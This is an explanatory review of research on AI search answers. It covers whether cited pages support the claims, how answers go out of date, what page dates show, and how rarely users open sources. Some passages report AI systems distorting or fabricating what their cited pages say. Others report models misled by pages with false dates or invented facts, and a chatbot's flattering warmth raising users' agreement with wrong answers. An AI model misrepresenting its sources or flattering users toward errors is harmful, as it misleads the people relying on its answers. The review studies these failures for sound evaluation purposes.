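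A contradiction between an AI overview and a cited page doesn't show which one is wrong. The overview is usually more likely to be wrong. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited page it only loops around it. The page can also be wrong or out of date.

The method was generous in other respects. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. It also passed if the support was only approximate. One overview gave around 10:30 p.m. as the end time for the 2026 Oscars. The closest evidence was a page giving that time for the 2025 ceremony and another giving the usual length, which the researchers counted as support. This evidence would probably fail the strict test from Rashkin and colleagues, which ties each statement to a time, much as the old election page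 did in the voter's case.

Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of the cited websites with that of the ordinary results on the same page, using an existing set of expert and crowd ratings from 0 to 1. The cited sites averaged 0.73 and the ordinary results 0.61, though the top three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the cited sites. The ratings covered only about 60% of the cited pages. A site's credibility was largely independent of how well its page supported the answer.

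### Can a language model judge the citations?

Both audits used a language model to read far more pages than people could. The researchers compared the model's labels with human ones on small samples. GPT-4o-mini matched the majority of three human annotators in 90.5% of 200 cases, and Grok matched human verdicts in 98 of 100. Agreement was high, but an error rate near 10% still matters for a finding of 30.6%, because the true figure could be several points higher or lower if most of the errors go in one direction.

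*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) audited medical AI Overviews using an automated judge, which found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. The judge was stricter than human coders, and adjusting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%).

A judge also depends on the text it receives. Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds because the pages they couldn't download were disproportionately from forums and blogs. That is a good argument for the figure on unsuitable sources, but a much weaker one for distortion, since nobody knows how accurately the models cited the missing pages. The judge could also overcount failures by labeling a genuine claim fabricated if the download missed part of a page or the page had changed since the model read it.

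The Claude models' low distortion rate may be weak evidence about their answers. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the judge saw the last two sentences of the answer before the citation mark. For Claude, the paper lists the "cited_text" field as the text to be judged. This field holds the short quotation that Anthropic's search tool attaches to each citation, so its words come from the source and not from the answer. If the judge received that quotation, it was comparing the page with itself. However, the paper elsewhere describes the judged text as part of the answer, so the researchers may have given the judge something other than the quotation.

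Differences between companies accounted for 88% of the variation in distortion and 96% of the variation in suitability. Seo and colleagues attribute this mainly to each company's search system, but differences in how the researchers extracted each company's citations would also appear as differences between companies. The suitability result is safer because it depends on the page, not the extracted sentence.

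### Which questions, and which version of the product?

Seo and colleagues chose communities where answers require expertise and companies have an incentive to influence them. Such questions are useful for finding problems, but they aren't typical of what people ask. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of which were about sports. Google also chooses when to show an overview, and says it does so when it has high confidence in the quality of the response. The models in CITETRACE had no such filter, because the researchers gave them all 11,200 questions.

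Products change quickly, too. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the searches that ChatGPT ran in the background between late March and late July 2026. ChatGPT sent more than one search query in every response they observed with GPT-5.2 Instant, but in only 6.2% of responses with GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI withdrew two of the four versions before the researchers finished collecting data. The GPT-5 model in CITETRACE dates from August 2025, so its results may not apply to newer versions.

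CITETRACE's results may also not apply to the chatbots most people use. It tested the models through programming interfaces, which let developers send questions to a model from their own software, and chatbots may search and cite differently. To compare the two, Jiang and colleagues put 80 questions to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's programming interface, 20 times each.

With GPT-5.5, an average of only 23.3% of the pages cited through the interface were also cited by ChatGPT in any of its 20 runs. The interface's citations included 13.0% of the pages that ChatGPT cited. These shares rose to 40.5% and 23.9% when comparing whole websites instead of pages. Even after adding every page that the interface had retrieved but not cited, and five pages of Google results, the researchers found only 26.2% of the pages that ChatGPT cited.

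Part of this mismatch comes from ChatGPT's inconsistency between runs. For a typical question, 44.5% of the pages it retrieved appeared in only one of the 20 runs, so two batches of ChatGPT responses would not match perfectly either. Jiang and colleagues also counted supporting pages grouped under a cited source, and users may not see those pages listed separately.

The study also did not test whether the cited pages supported the answers, so ChatGPT's citations could be better than the interface's, worse, or about as good but from different pages. It does show that anyone who audits ChatGPT through the interface is checking a different set of citations from the one ChatGPT's users see.

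The number of citations can differ as well. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of questions about mental health, ChatGPT gave an average of 22.0 citations per response. GPT-5.4 mini, tested through the interface, gave 3.8, largely because it didn't search at all for about half of the questions. ChatGPT may have been running a different model, so the interface may not be the cause. Google's figures were close, at 10.3 citations in AI Overviews and 11.5 from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A difference as large as ChatGPT's would make the per-response rates in CITETRACE a poor guide to the product, even if the rate per citation were the same.

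Researchers who test the product directly can attribute answers to the wrong model if they don't check which one is responding. In two of the sessions that Jiang and colleagues ran, ChatGPT switched to a different model without notice, after 14 responses in one and 16 in the other.

### Why the results don't fit on one scale

The percentages from these audits look comparable but describe different things.

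| Audit | What it counts | What it compares this with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, recall | Sentences, with or without a citation | Pages cited in that sentence | 51.5% fully supported |
| Liu and colleagues, precision | Citations | The sentence containing the citation | 74.5% support it |
| Seo and colleagues | Citations whose page was readable | Up to two sentences | 61.2% supported, 30.6% distorted |
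| Xu and colleagues | Single claims, with or without a citation | Every readable page cited in the overview | 89.0% supported |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Statements with readable citations | Pages cited for that statement | 56.7% supported, after correction |

The answer about the bridge had a recall of 50% and a precision of 60%. Xu and colleagues' method would divide it into five claims: the opening year, the length, the traffic, the closure and that the bridge is the oldest in the county. Page A now counts for the last sentence as well, so the cited pages support every claim except the closure, and the answer scores 80%.

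The two audits of AI Overviews show how widely the results of such methods can differ. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in their health category, compared with 56.7% of the statements in the medical audit. The audits used different questions, judges and rules for matching claims to pages, and Xu and colleagues' health category contained only 74 overviews, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

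For the same reason, the rise from 51.5% in 2023 to 89.0% in 2026 does not measure progress. AI search may well have improved, but Xu and colleagues would probably have reported a higher number than Liu and colleagues even for the same answers. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat one audit with the same questions and judge. Seo and colleagues propose doing this every quarter with their 11,200 questions, which would at least show whether the models available through programming interfaces are improving.

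## How does an answer go out of date, and what can a date marker show?

An answer goes out of date when a fact changes but the text behind the answer does not. That text can be the model's training data or a page the system has just fetched, and in both cases the answer reads the same as when it was correct. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in factory workers called for intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American limits and expressed no doubt, although the EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024.

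### Six dates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a medicines agency lowered the maximum dose of a drug on March 1, 2026. That December, a chatbot still gives the old dose and cites a hospital's web page. At least six dates are connected with this answer.

| Kind of date | In this example | What happened then |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | June 2026 | The model's training data ended, according to its developer |
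| Effective cutoff for this subject | Late 2025 | The model's knowledge of this drug really ran out |
| Publication date | May 2023 | The hospital put the page online |
| Last edit | August 2026 | Someone repaired a broken link |
| Retrieval date | December 1, 2026 | The system fetched the page |
| End of validity | February 28, 2026 | The dose on the page stopped being correct |

Only the last date shows whether the answer is out of date. The stated cutoff, the last edit and the retrieval date all fall after the change, so they make the answer look current. The publication date might make a reader suspicious, but the reader would have the same reason to suspect a 2023 page about a drug whose dose had never changed.

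In *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026) also distinguish a document's age from whether its content still holds, as part of a framework for AI search developed with the Chinese search company Baidu. A recent article can repeat a policy that has since been replaced, and an old document can state the rule still in force. Ordinary search checks whether a page was published recently enough for the question. They propose comparing the time the content describes with an expiry time, which depends on the question and when someone asks it. The expiry time is hard to determine because a page written before a change usually can't mention that change.

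A reader checking a drug guideline needs to know which edition is in force and whether a later safety notice has changed it. The publication date helps a reader who knows when the latest edition came out. For a law, the reader needs to know when a provision took effect, which may be later than when legislators passed it, and has to compare that date with the date of the events in question. A dispute about something that happened in 2024 may depend on the law as it stood then. For an election deadline, as in the voter's case, the reader needs to know which election it applies to.

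### Why a single cutoff misleads

Stated cutoffs do not all describe the same thing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists two dates for the model Nemotron 3 Ultra: September 2025 for the data used in its initial training and May 2026 for the data used afterwards. The review gives June 2026 for Anthropic's current models but found no stated cutoff in its sources for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models generate research ideas, estimates DeepSeek-V4-Flash's cutoff as about May 2025 based on the company's summary of its training content, or July based on a test of the model's behavior.

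The date a model's data ends is also a poor guide to how much data there was on each subject. Pęzik and colleagues cite earlier research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that models' effective cutoffs often differ from the stated ones, partly because collections of web pages contain so much older material. Some facts can also be more out of date than others. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models whose data ended around 2023 on 18 recurring facts, each worded three ways. Some answers were right for 2023 and others for earlier years, so they did not point to a single date.

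LLMLagBench tests for dates after which a model knows less about the news. Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model turn some of them into roughly 8,400 questions. They kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out, such as one asking for the date of an actor's death. Each model answered all of them without searching and was told to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical method marked the dates at which the average score dropped suddenly.

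Claude Sonnet 4 had a stated cutoff of January 2025. It averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. It declined to answer 47% of the questions about the middle period. The stated cutoff was therefore close to the point where the model's knowledge stopped, but users could not tell from it that this knowledge was patchy for almost two years before then.

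| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff given by the model itself | Drops that the benchmark detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
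| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023 and September 2023 |

Asking a model for its own cutoff is a poor way to find it. When asked, gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost three years before the cutoff its developer reports. Llama gave the correct date, but it may have been repeating text from its prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes a template that adds text to every conversation with Llama, which the user does not normally see. That text includes a cutoff of December 2023, just above today's date.

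Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the partial cutoffs may come from separate rounds of training. The drop in early 2023 needs a different explanation. At least eleven models from nine companies show a drop dated February 19 or 26, 2023, and it is unlikely that so many companies finished collecting data in the same two weeks. Perhaps the questions get harder at that point, or the web text that all the companies use becomes sparser. The later drops differ between models, so they are better evidence about each one. Even these drops only measure how a model responds, since a model trained to decline questions about events after a certain date will score badly on them whether or not its training data covered those events.

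Models sometimes have information about events after their stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee." They asked a version of GPT-4o with an October 2023 cutoff when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it didn't identify a meeting. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Companies can also add recent facts by hand. Claude's system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) reportedly mentioned the January 2025 US presidential inauguration when the model's cutoff was November 2024.

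### Old answers from models that know the new ones

A model can learn a new fact and still give the old one. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) studied this using a reform that changed thousands of facts on one day. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and redrew most of their wards. The former province of Bình Dương, for example, is now part of Ho Chi Minh City.

Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province various old addresses are in. When the question began by mentioning the 2025 reorganization, 20 models gave the new province at least half the time, which Phan and Nguyen took as a sign that those models knew about the reform. Without that hint, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. Beginning the question with "as of" and a recent month raised that rate to 100% for six of the 20. It helped others much less, and Claude Haiku 5.5 still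 gave only the old province 62% of the time.

The position of the date made a large difference. With today's date in the system prompt, where developers often put it, and step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and "as of" in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Phan and Nguyen added these comparisons after the main experiment and used only 80 addresses, so the comparisons can show only large differences like these.

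Someone who types an old address may want the old province, so the old answer is not always a mistake in this test. The researchers therefore also asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of cases, which suggests that they had been taking the old addresses literally. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform, so a literal reading does not explain its answers.

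Asking for recent information can also introduce errors. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began assigning wards in unchanged provinces to neighboring ones, and their accuracy on those wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points.

A model with a cutoff later than July 2025 could have learned about the reform, but a particular answer may still not take it into account. Including the date in the question is an easy precaution, though the answer still needs checking.

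### Why retrieval does not solve the problem

Retrieval gives a model access to newer facts, but the old versions remain online too. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test of this problem. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences whose facts had changed, then used those sentences to generate 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They also built a search engine over 219,463 current and historical documents.

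On a sample of 10,000 questions, an ordinary search put an outdated document in the first five results 88% of the time and a document with the current answer 87% of the time. When the search favored newer documents, outdated ones appeared only 50% of the time, but documents with the current answer also appeared less often, at 70%.

Ouyang and colleagues then gave models fixed sets of passages and scored them by subtracting the percentage of wrong or misleading answers from the percentage of correct ones, with expressions of uncertainty counting as zero. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.0 with one passage containing the current answer and six that were on the topic but didn't contain it. When an outdated passage replaced one of those six, the score fell to 63.9, with 79.8% of answers correct and 15.9% wrong.

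The model had the dates it needed to avoid this, since the prompt included the current date, each document's last modification date, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. Passage order also had a large effect. Llama scored 75.1 with the newest passage first and 51.2 with the oldest first. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B showed the reverse pattern, scoring −2.8 with the newest first and 44.0 with the oldest first, so no single order would suit both models.

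Those models date from 2024, and newer ones seem to handle a simple conflict better. Phan and Nguyen gave models old and new passages about the Vietnamese reform together. Five models with prior knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers in 0% to 5% of cases, compared with 14% to 30% for seven small models without it. Adding a date to each passage helped the small models by at most 4 percentage points. The five also differed from the others in size or developer, so it isn't clear how much their prior knowledge helped.

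Stronger systems still get many harder questions wrong. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 144 questions about fast-changing facts, with and without web search. Many of the questions require combining information from several pages. Search raised the share of correct answers from 48.6% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4, the best of the 13, and from 26.4% to 49.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

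The researchers traced failures by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, first checking whether the search had found the necessary information. They then reran the model with only the right documents and, if it succeeded, ran it again with the other search results added. If it failed this second rerun, the added results had distracted it. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures they reviewed involved a problem after retrieval, and 27.8% involved the search itself. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Some failures could have both causes. The researchers had also found mistakes in the answer key, and 76% of these were answers that had changed since they were recorded.

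Hu and colleagues next replaced live search with fixed sets of documents, in order to see which kinds of document mislead a model. The sets were of roughly similar length. These are the results for GPT-5.4 mini:

| Documents added to the ones with the right answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
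| All of these, plus old pages with new dates and pages with invented facts | 43.1% |
| The same, with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone did fairly little damage, probably because a model can avoid them by choosing the newest document. This fails when a newer page is about something else or when someone has put a new date on an old one. In a further test, swapping the dates of outdated and correct documents without changing the text lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Swapping website names between unreliable and correct documents lowered it by 23.6 points.

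The last two rows of the table rely on artificial documents. Some of these may have made a question impossible to answer, although two people who checked 30 questions found no such case. The result for swapped dates matters most for date markers, because if a wrong date misleads the model, a user who checks the answer against that same date will not notice the error.

### Where a page's date comes from

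A web page has no single official date. To compare AI answer engines with Google, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted dates from thousands of pages in *Navigating the Shift*. Their software searched each page's hidden metadata, structured data labeled "datePublished" or "dateModified", time tags, and visible text. If it found several dates, it used the publication date rather than the modification date. It would therefore have dated the hospital page in the drug example to May 2023, while software that put modification dates first would have chosen August 2026.

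Many pages have no usable date. For questions about cars, Chen and colleagues could date only 44% of the pages from Google's results and 43% of those cited by Perplexity Sonar Pro. A display that used the same method would leave the date blank for more than half of these pages.

The text on a dated page may not be from that date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested Google's option to show only pages from before a chosen day (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026). Researchers use this option to test AI forecasters on past events without revealing the outcome. Of 38,879 pages retrieved for 393 forecasting questions, 33.2% contained information from after the chosen day. DuckDuckGo's date filter did about as badly, at 34.5%. On Google, the share was 46.3% for chosen days in 2021 and 26.6% for those in 2025, probably because people had had longer to edit the older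 pages. A language model judged whether pages contained later information, so the exact figures are uncertain.

El Lahib and colleagues describe several ways a web page can contain information later than its date. A missile database first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023 because its publishers kept updating it. An article from 2016 had not changed, but a list of related stories on the same page mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Another page listed its last update as 2020, but its text referred to Finland joining NATO in 2023.

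In these cases the date makes a page look older than some of its contents. The opposite error, a recent date on old text, is more dangerous for a reader worried about outdated information, and it could occur on the voter's election page. El Lahib and colleagues did not measure how common it is. In either case, the date describes the whole page, even though an editor can add one new sentence and leave all the old ones in place.

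### A score for freshness

Chen and colleagues combined the ages of pages and the missing dates into one number. For *n* pages with a date, each with an age in days, the freshness score is:

F = (1/n) × Σ 1 / (1 + age)

adjusted score = F × (pages with a date ÷ all pages)

Suppose an answer cites four pages. One came out today, one is 9 days old, one is 99 days old, and the fourth has no date. The dated pages contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so F is their average, 1.11 ÷ 3 = 0.37. Three of the four pages have a date, so the adjusted score is 0.37 × 0.75, or about 0.28. This is the same as averaging all four pages with the undated one scored zero, as though it were infinitely old.

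The score depends heavily on the newest pages. If today's page were 9 days old instead, the adjusted score would drop from 0.28 to about 0.05. A page from two months ago contributes 0.016 and one from two years ago 0.001, so the score barely distinguishes them, although the difference in age could matter for a guideline or a law. The median age is easier to interpret.

The researchers asked each system 100 questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars, all calling for product rankings, and collected up to ten pages per question.

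| System | Electronics: median age | Electronics: pages with a date | Cars: median age | Cars: pages with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 92.5% | 148 days | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93.0% | 162 days | 73.4% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 63.0% | 217 days | 42.6% |
| Google Search | 130 days | 61.5% | 493 days | 44.3% |

All three AI systems cited newer pages than Google returned. By the adjusted score, GPT-4o came first for electronics, narrowly ahead of Claude, even though its median page was older than Claude's. Claude came first for cars. The medians leave out undated pages, so Google's median for cars covers fewer than half of the pages it returned. The study measured the age of the pages but not whether their information was still accurate, so the newer pages were not necessarily more reliable.

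### What each marker can establish

| Marker | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff note | Without searching, the model is unlikely to know about later events | Whether it knows about earlier ones and uses that knowledge |
| Publication date | The original text can't report later events | Whether the fact still holds, and whether anyone has edited the text |
| Last-edited date | Someone, or some software, changed the page then | Whether anyone checked this particular fact |
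| Retrieval date | The text was available to the system that day | How old the text already was |
| "Valid as of" or "applies to" | The time or event for which someone vouches for the fact | Whether they are right, and what has changed since |
| "Superseded" or "retracted" | Someone has recorded that the work was replaced or withdrawn | Whether a document without the label is still current |

These entries assume that the marker is accurate, which is a large assumption for page dates. A cutoff note also matters little when an answer is based on a search, and users can't always tell whether the system searched.

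Current products make the less informative markers easiest to find. Developers usually publish cutoffs in their documentation, though Hu and colleagues found none for five of the 13 models they examined. The citations in Anthropic's and OpenAI's search tools have no place to record when a fact holds or whether a source has been retracted. Unless the developer adds that information, users see it only if the model includes it in the answer or they find it on the cited page.

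A "valid as of" date would come closest to what most users need, but its value depends on who supplies it. If an election office labels a deadline "for the election of November 3, 2026", a voter can rely on that almost completely. If a chatbot writes "as of December 2026", the date itself needs support, because it may mean only that the chatbot answered in December, perhaps from a page published in 2023. The test in *Stale-Document Poisoning* showed that explicit periods of validity also help models, at least large ones.

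A label for superseded or retracted work shows only that a source has been replaced or withdrawn, but it shows this with more certainty than a date does. It works best when it links to the replacement, because a reader who learns only that a dosing guideline is obsolete still doesn't know the right dose. The label also depends on someone recording the change and the system matching that record to the copy it cites. If the system cites a news article about a withdrawn study, for example, a label attached to the study may never appear.

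## How often do people open the sources?

Few readers open the cited page, even though much of what they need to judge an answer, including most dates, appears only there. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 900 US adults let researchers record their browsing in March 2025. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to result pages with a summary.

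### Clicks from Google and ChatGPT

That 1% is a share of all visits to pages with a summary, including visits by people who never read it or had no reason to doubt it. The panel made 68,879 different searches, and 12,593 of them (18%) produced a summary. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

The researchers had to infer these clicks. Their records contained web addresses and times, so they reran the searches in April and checked whether the next page a person visited matched a link. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that they compared only the first three links in each summary, the most a desktop page then showed without another click. A phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more". The method missed clicks on a fourth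 or later link, but it counted clicks on any page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as clicks on the summary. A repeat today would have to count more links, since Xu and colleagues found a median of eight references per overview in spring 2026.

Pew's data cannot show that the summaries caused people to click less, because Google shows summaries for some kinds of search more than others. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tested for a causal effect with a randomized experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 US Chrome users installed an extension that silently removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview was hidden. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with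 the overview and 54% without it. Satisfaction with Google was the same in both groups.

That is a drop of 38%, or 39.8% in a revised version of the paper described by PPC Land. The figure includes clicks from anywhere on the page, so it doesn't show how many people used the overview's own links. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, by Agarwal and Sen, found that the remaining visits were neither longer nor more engaged. They should have been if overviews discouraged only idle clicks.

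*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) has the best log data for ChatGPT. It covers US households' desktop use from October 2024 to July 2025. Households visited an outside site in 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% made no recorded visit to an outside site from it during this period.

A session here is one conversation without a gap of more than an hour. It may contain many answers, so the rate per answer is probably lower than 5.4%. But ChatGPT didn't search the web in some sessions, and those may have offered no links to click. The monthly rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7% while OpenAI was opening web search to more users. The rate also varied with what people were doing, and 12.9% of sessions surrounded by visits to academic research sites led to an outside visit.

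### Wikipedia before AI answers

People rarely opened references before AI wrote the answers, either. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged how readers of English Wikipedia used references over four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile). The articles cited 24 million different web addresses, and 93% of them got no clicks that month.

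By this measure, people open the sources in Google's AI summaries at least as often as those in an encyclopedia. On an ordinary results page, people often have to open a link to get their answer, but a link beside a finished answer offers proof or further reading, and most people have long ignored such links.

Even a tiny click rate can add up to a lot of checking. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) counted more than 14 million reference clicks in one month of 2019. A Wikipedia reader who finds an unsupported sentence can correct it for later readers. A chatbot usually writes its answer for one person, so if that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

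### Nine systems and twelve students

Logs don't show whether someone cared if the answer was right. Ouyang and Narechania asked people to judge accuracy, as part of their wider study of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Hunyuan, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen.

Claude and Grok both marked references in the text, but Claude also placed them before the answer and Grok placed them after it. Grok and Gemini had a sidebar, DeepSeek marked its references with numbers, and Qwen let users highlight text to cite or quote it. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer, while DeepSeek averaged 2.1. Claude gave 10 every time, which the researchers suspect is a fixed setting.

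They gave CRAAP scores, out of 4 for each criterion, to 1,517 references from the answers to 30 questions.

| Criterion | Highest average | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | ChatGPT, 3.39 | Hunyuan, 1.76 |
| Relevance | Claude, 3.52 | Qwen, 2.03 |
| Authority | DeepSeek, 3.27 | Mistral, 2.36 |
| Accuracy | ChatGPT, 3.25 | Qwen, 2.27 |
| Purpose (objectivity) | Claude and Gemini, 3.12 | Qwen, 2.21 |
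| Total out of 20 | ChatGPT and Claude, 15.48 | Hunyuan, 11.65 |

Twelve undergraduates then used all nine systems. The researchers asked them to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but did not mention references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system, and students always hovered more than they clicked. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and it was high even for systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen.

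With only 12 students, the study can show that people sometimes judge an answer's accuracy without opening its sources, but not how common this is. If 3 people in a random sample of 12 do something, the share in the whole population could plausibly be from about 5% to 57%. One student who clicked every time could add about 8 percentage points to a system's click rate, so the ranking of the systems means little. The paper also doesn't specify whether the rates are percentages of answers or of individual references. A student who opened one of an answer's ten references would score 100% by the first measure and 10% by the second.

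A student can be satisfied with a clear answer and still doubt it, so high satisfaction combined with little checking doesn't necessarily show the "trust gap" that Ouyang and Narechania see as possible. Some of the questions also gave students little reason to check. For example, one asked why leaves change color in the fall, and a wrong answer to that would have harmed nobody.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

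A larger experiment found far more checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. For each person, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals first showed that they recognized themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins, which was correct, or Asian elephants.

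In one part of the design, some participants got a neutral chatbot and others got a warm one that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" Everyone could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that searched Google for the question, or go to any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Participants tended to check everything or nothing. Eighty-two people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool or AI summary for each of the six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did for only some questions. People who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a poor way to catch its mistakes.

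People also looked at ordinary web pages more often when they thought the question was too hard for a chatbot. They did plenty of checking, but not detectably more when the answer was wrong. The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference either.

People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more likely to answer correctly. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore reflect the kind of people who use several AI tools rather than the extra checking.

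The researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict, so this doesn't show that checking is useless. They took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so someone who searched was likely to find the same error. For most factual questions, a search would probably help more. One of the correct answers became outdated soon after the experiment, when updated figures moved Guyana ahead of Suriname as the country with the most forest per person.

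General trust in chatbots made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Believing that a question was too hard for the chatbot had the opposite effect, and it lowered accuracy on right answers more than it raised it on wrong ones.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. It had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one among three other options.

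These checking rates are probably much higher than in daily life. Participants had a search button on the page and a small bonus for accuracy, and they knew that the extension was recording them. Pressing the search button could also count as opening a page, even if the person opened none of the results.

### What people say they do

People report more clicking in surveys than most logs record. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey by Ipsos in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

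The survey was part of a study launched by the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), which describes itself as a champion of "premium online publishers" (Reeves, 2026, *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*). Its members lose visitors when people stop at the AI answer, which is a reason for caution about its conclusions. But that doesn't explain the high figures, because publishers who want to show that AI is taking their readers would benefit from a lower number.

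A more likely explanation is that surveys count people and logs count occasions. Suppose 26% of users open a source once in every twenty answers and the rest never do. Then 26% can truthfully say that they click, yet only 1.3% of answers get a click. Similarly, in the ChatGPT logs, outside visits accompanied only 5.4% of sessions, but 25.6% of households made at least one in ten months. That figure is close to the survey's 26% partly by luck, since the countries, periods and questions differ.

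| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Wikipedia page views with a click on a reference | 0.29% |
| Pew Research Center | Visits to Google pages with an AI summary in which someone clicked a link in the summary | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT sessions with a visit to any outside site | 5.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT households with at least one such visit in ten months | 25.6% |
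| Reeves | ChatGPT users who say they would click a media link | 26% |

The survey question was also about what people would do, and people don't always do what they say they would. The chatbot experiment is rare in recording both what people said and what they did. Asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the answers, 115 of the 199 participants said their checking depended on the circumstances. Yet only 54 had opened ordinary web pages for some questions and not others. Some of the rest may have been selective in their use of AI tools, but many probably checked less selectively than they said.

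Surveys are more useful for finding out why people don't open the sources. About a third of the Ipsos respondents felt no need to click if they completely trusted the source, and about a third felt the same if they completely distrusted it. AOP's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) mentions only the finding about trusted sources. A trusted name beside an answer doesn't show that the page supports the claim, though it may well reassure people.

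### Does a missing click mean a missing check?

A low click rate could mean that people accept answers blindly, or that they check in some other way, or that they ask a lot of questions that don't need checking. A simple formula separates these possibilities:

click rate = w × c × v + o

Here *w* is the share of answers worth checking, *c* is the share of those answers that people check, and *v* is the share of those checks that go through a cited link. The last term, *o*, covers clicks for any other reason.

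Suppose that 10% of answers are worth checking, people check half of those, and a fifth of the checks go through a citation. Ignoring other clicks, people click a citation in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%, of answers. If instead half of all answers are worth checking, and people check only 2% of those but always use the citation, the rate is still 1%. The first group is fairly careful and the second is reckless, but Pew's figure would be the same for both.

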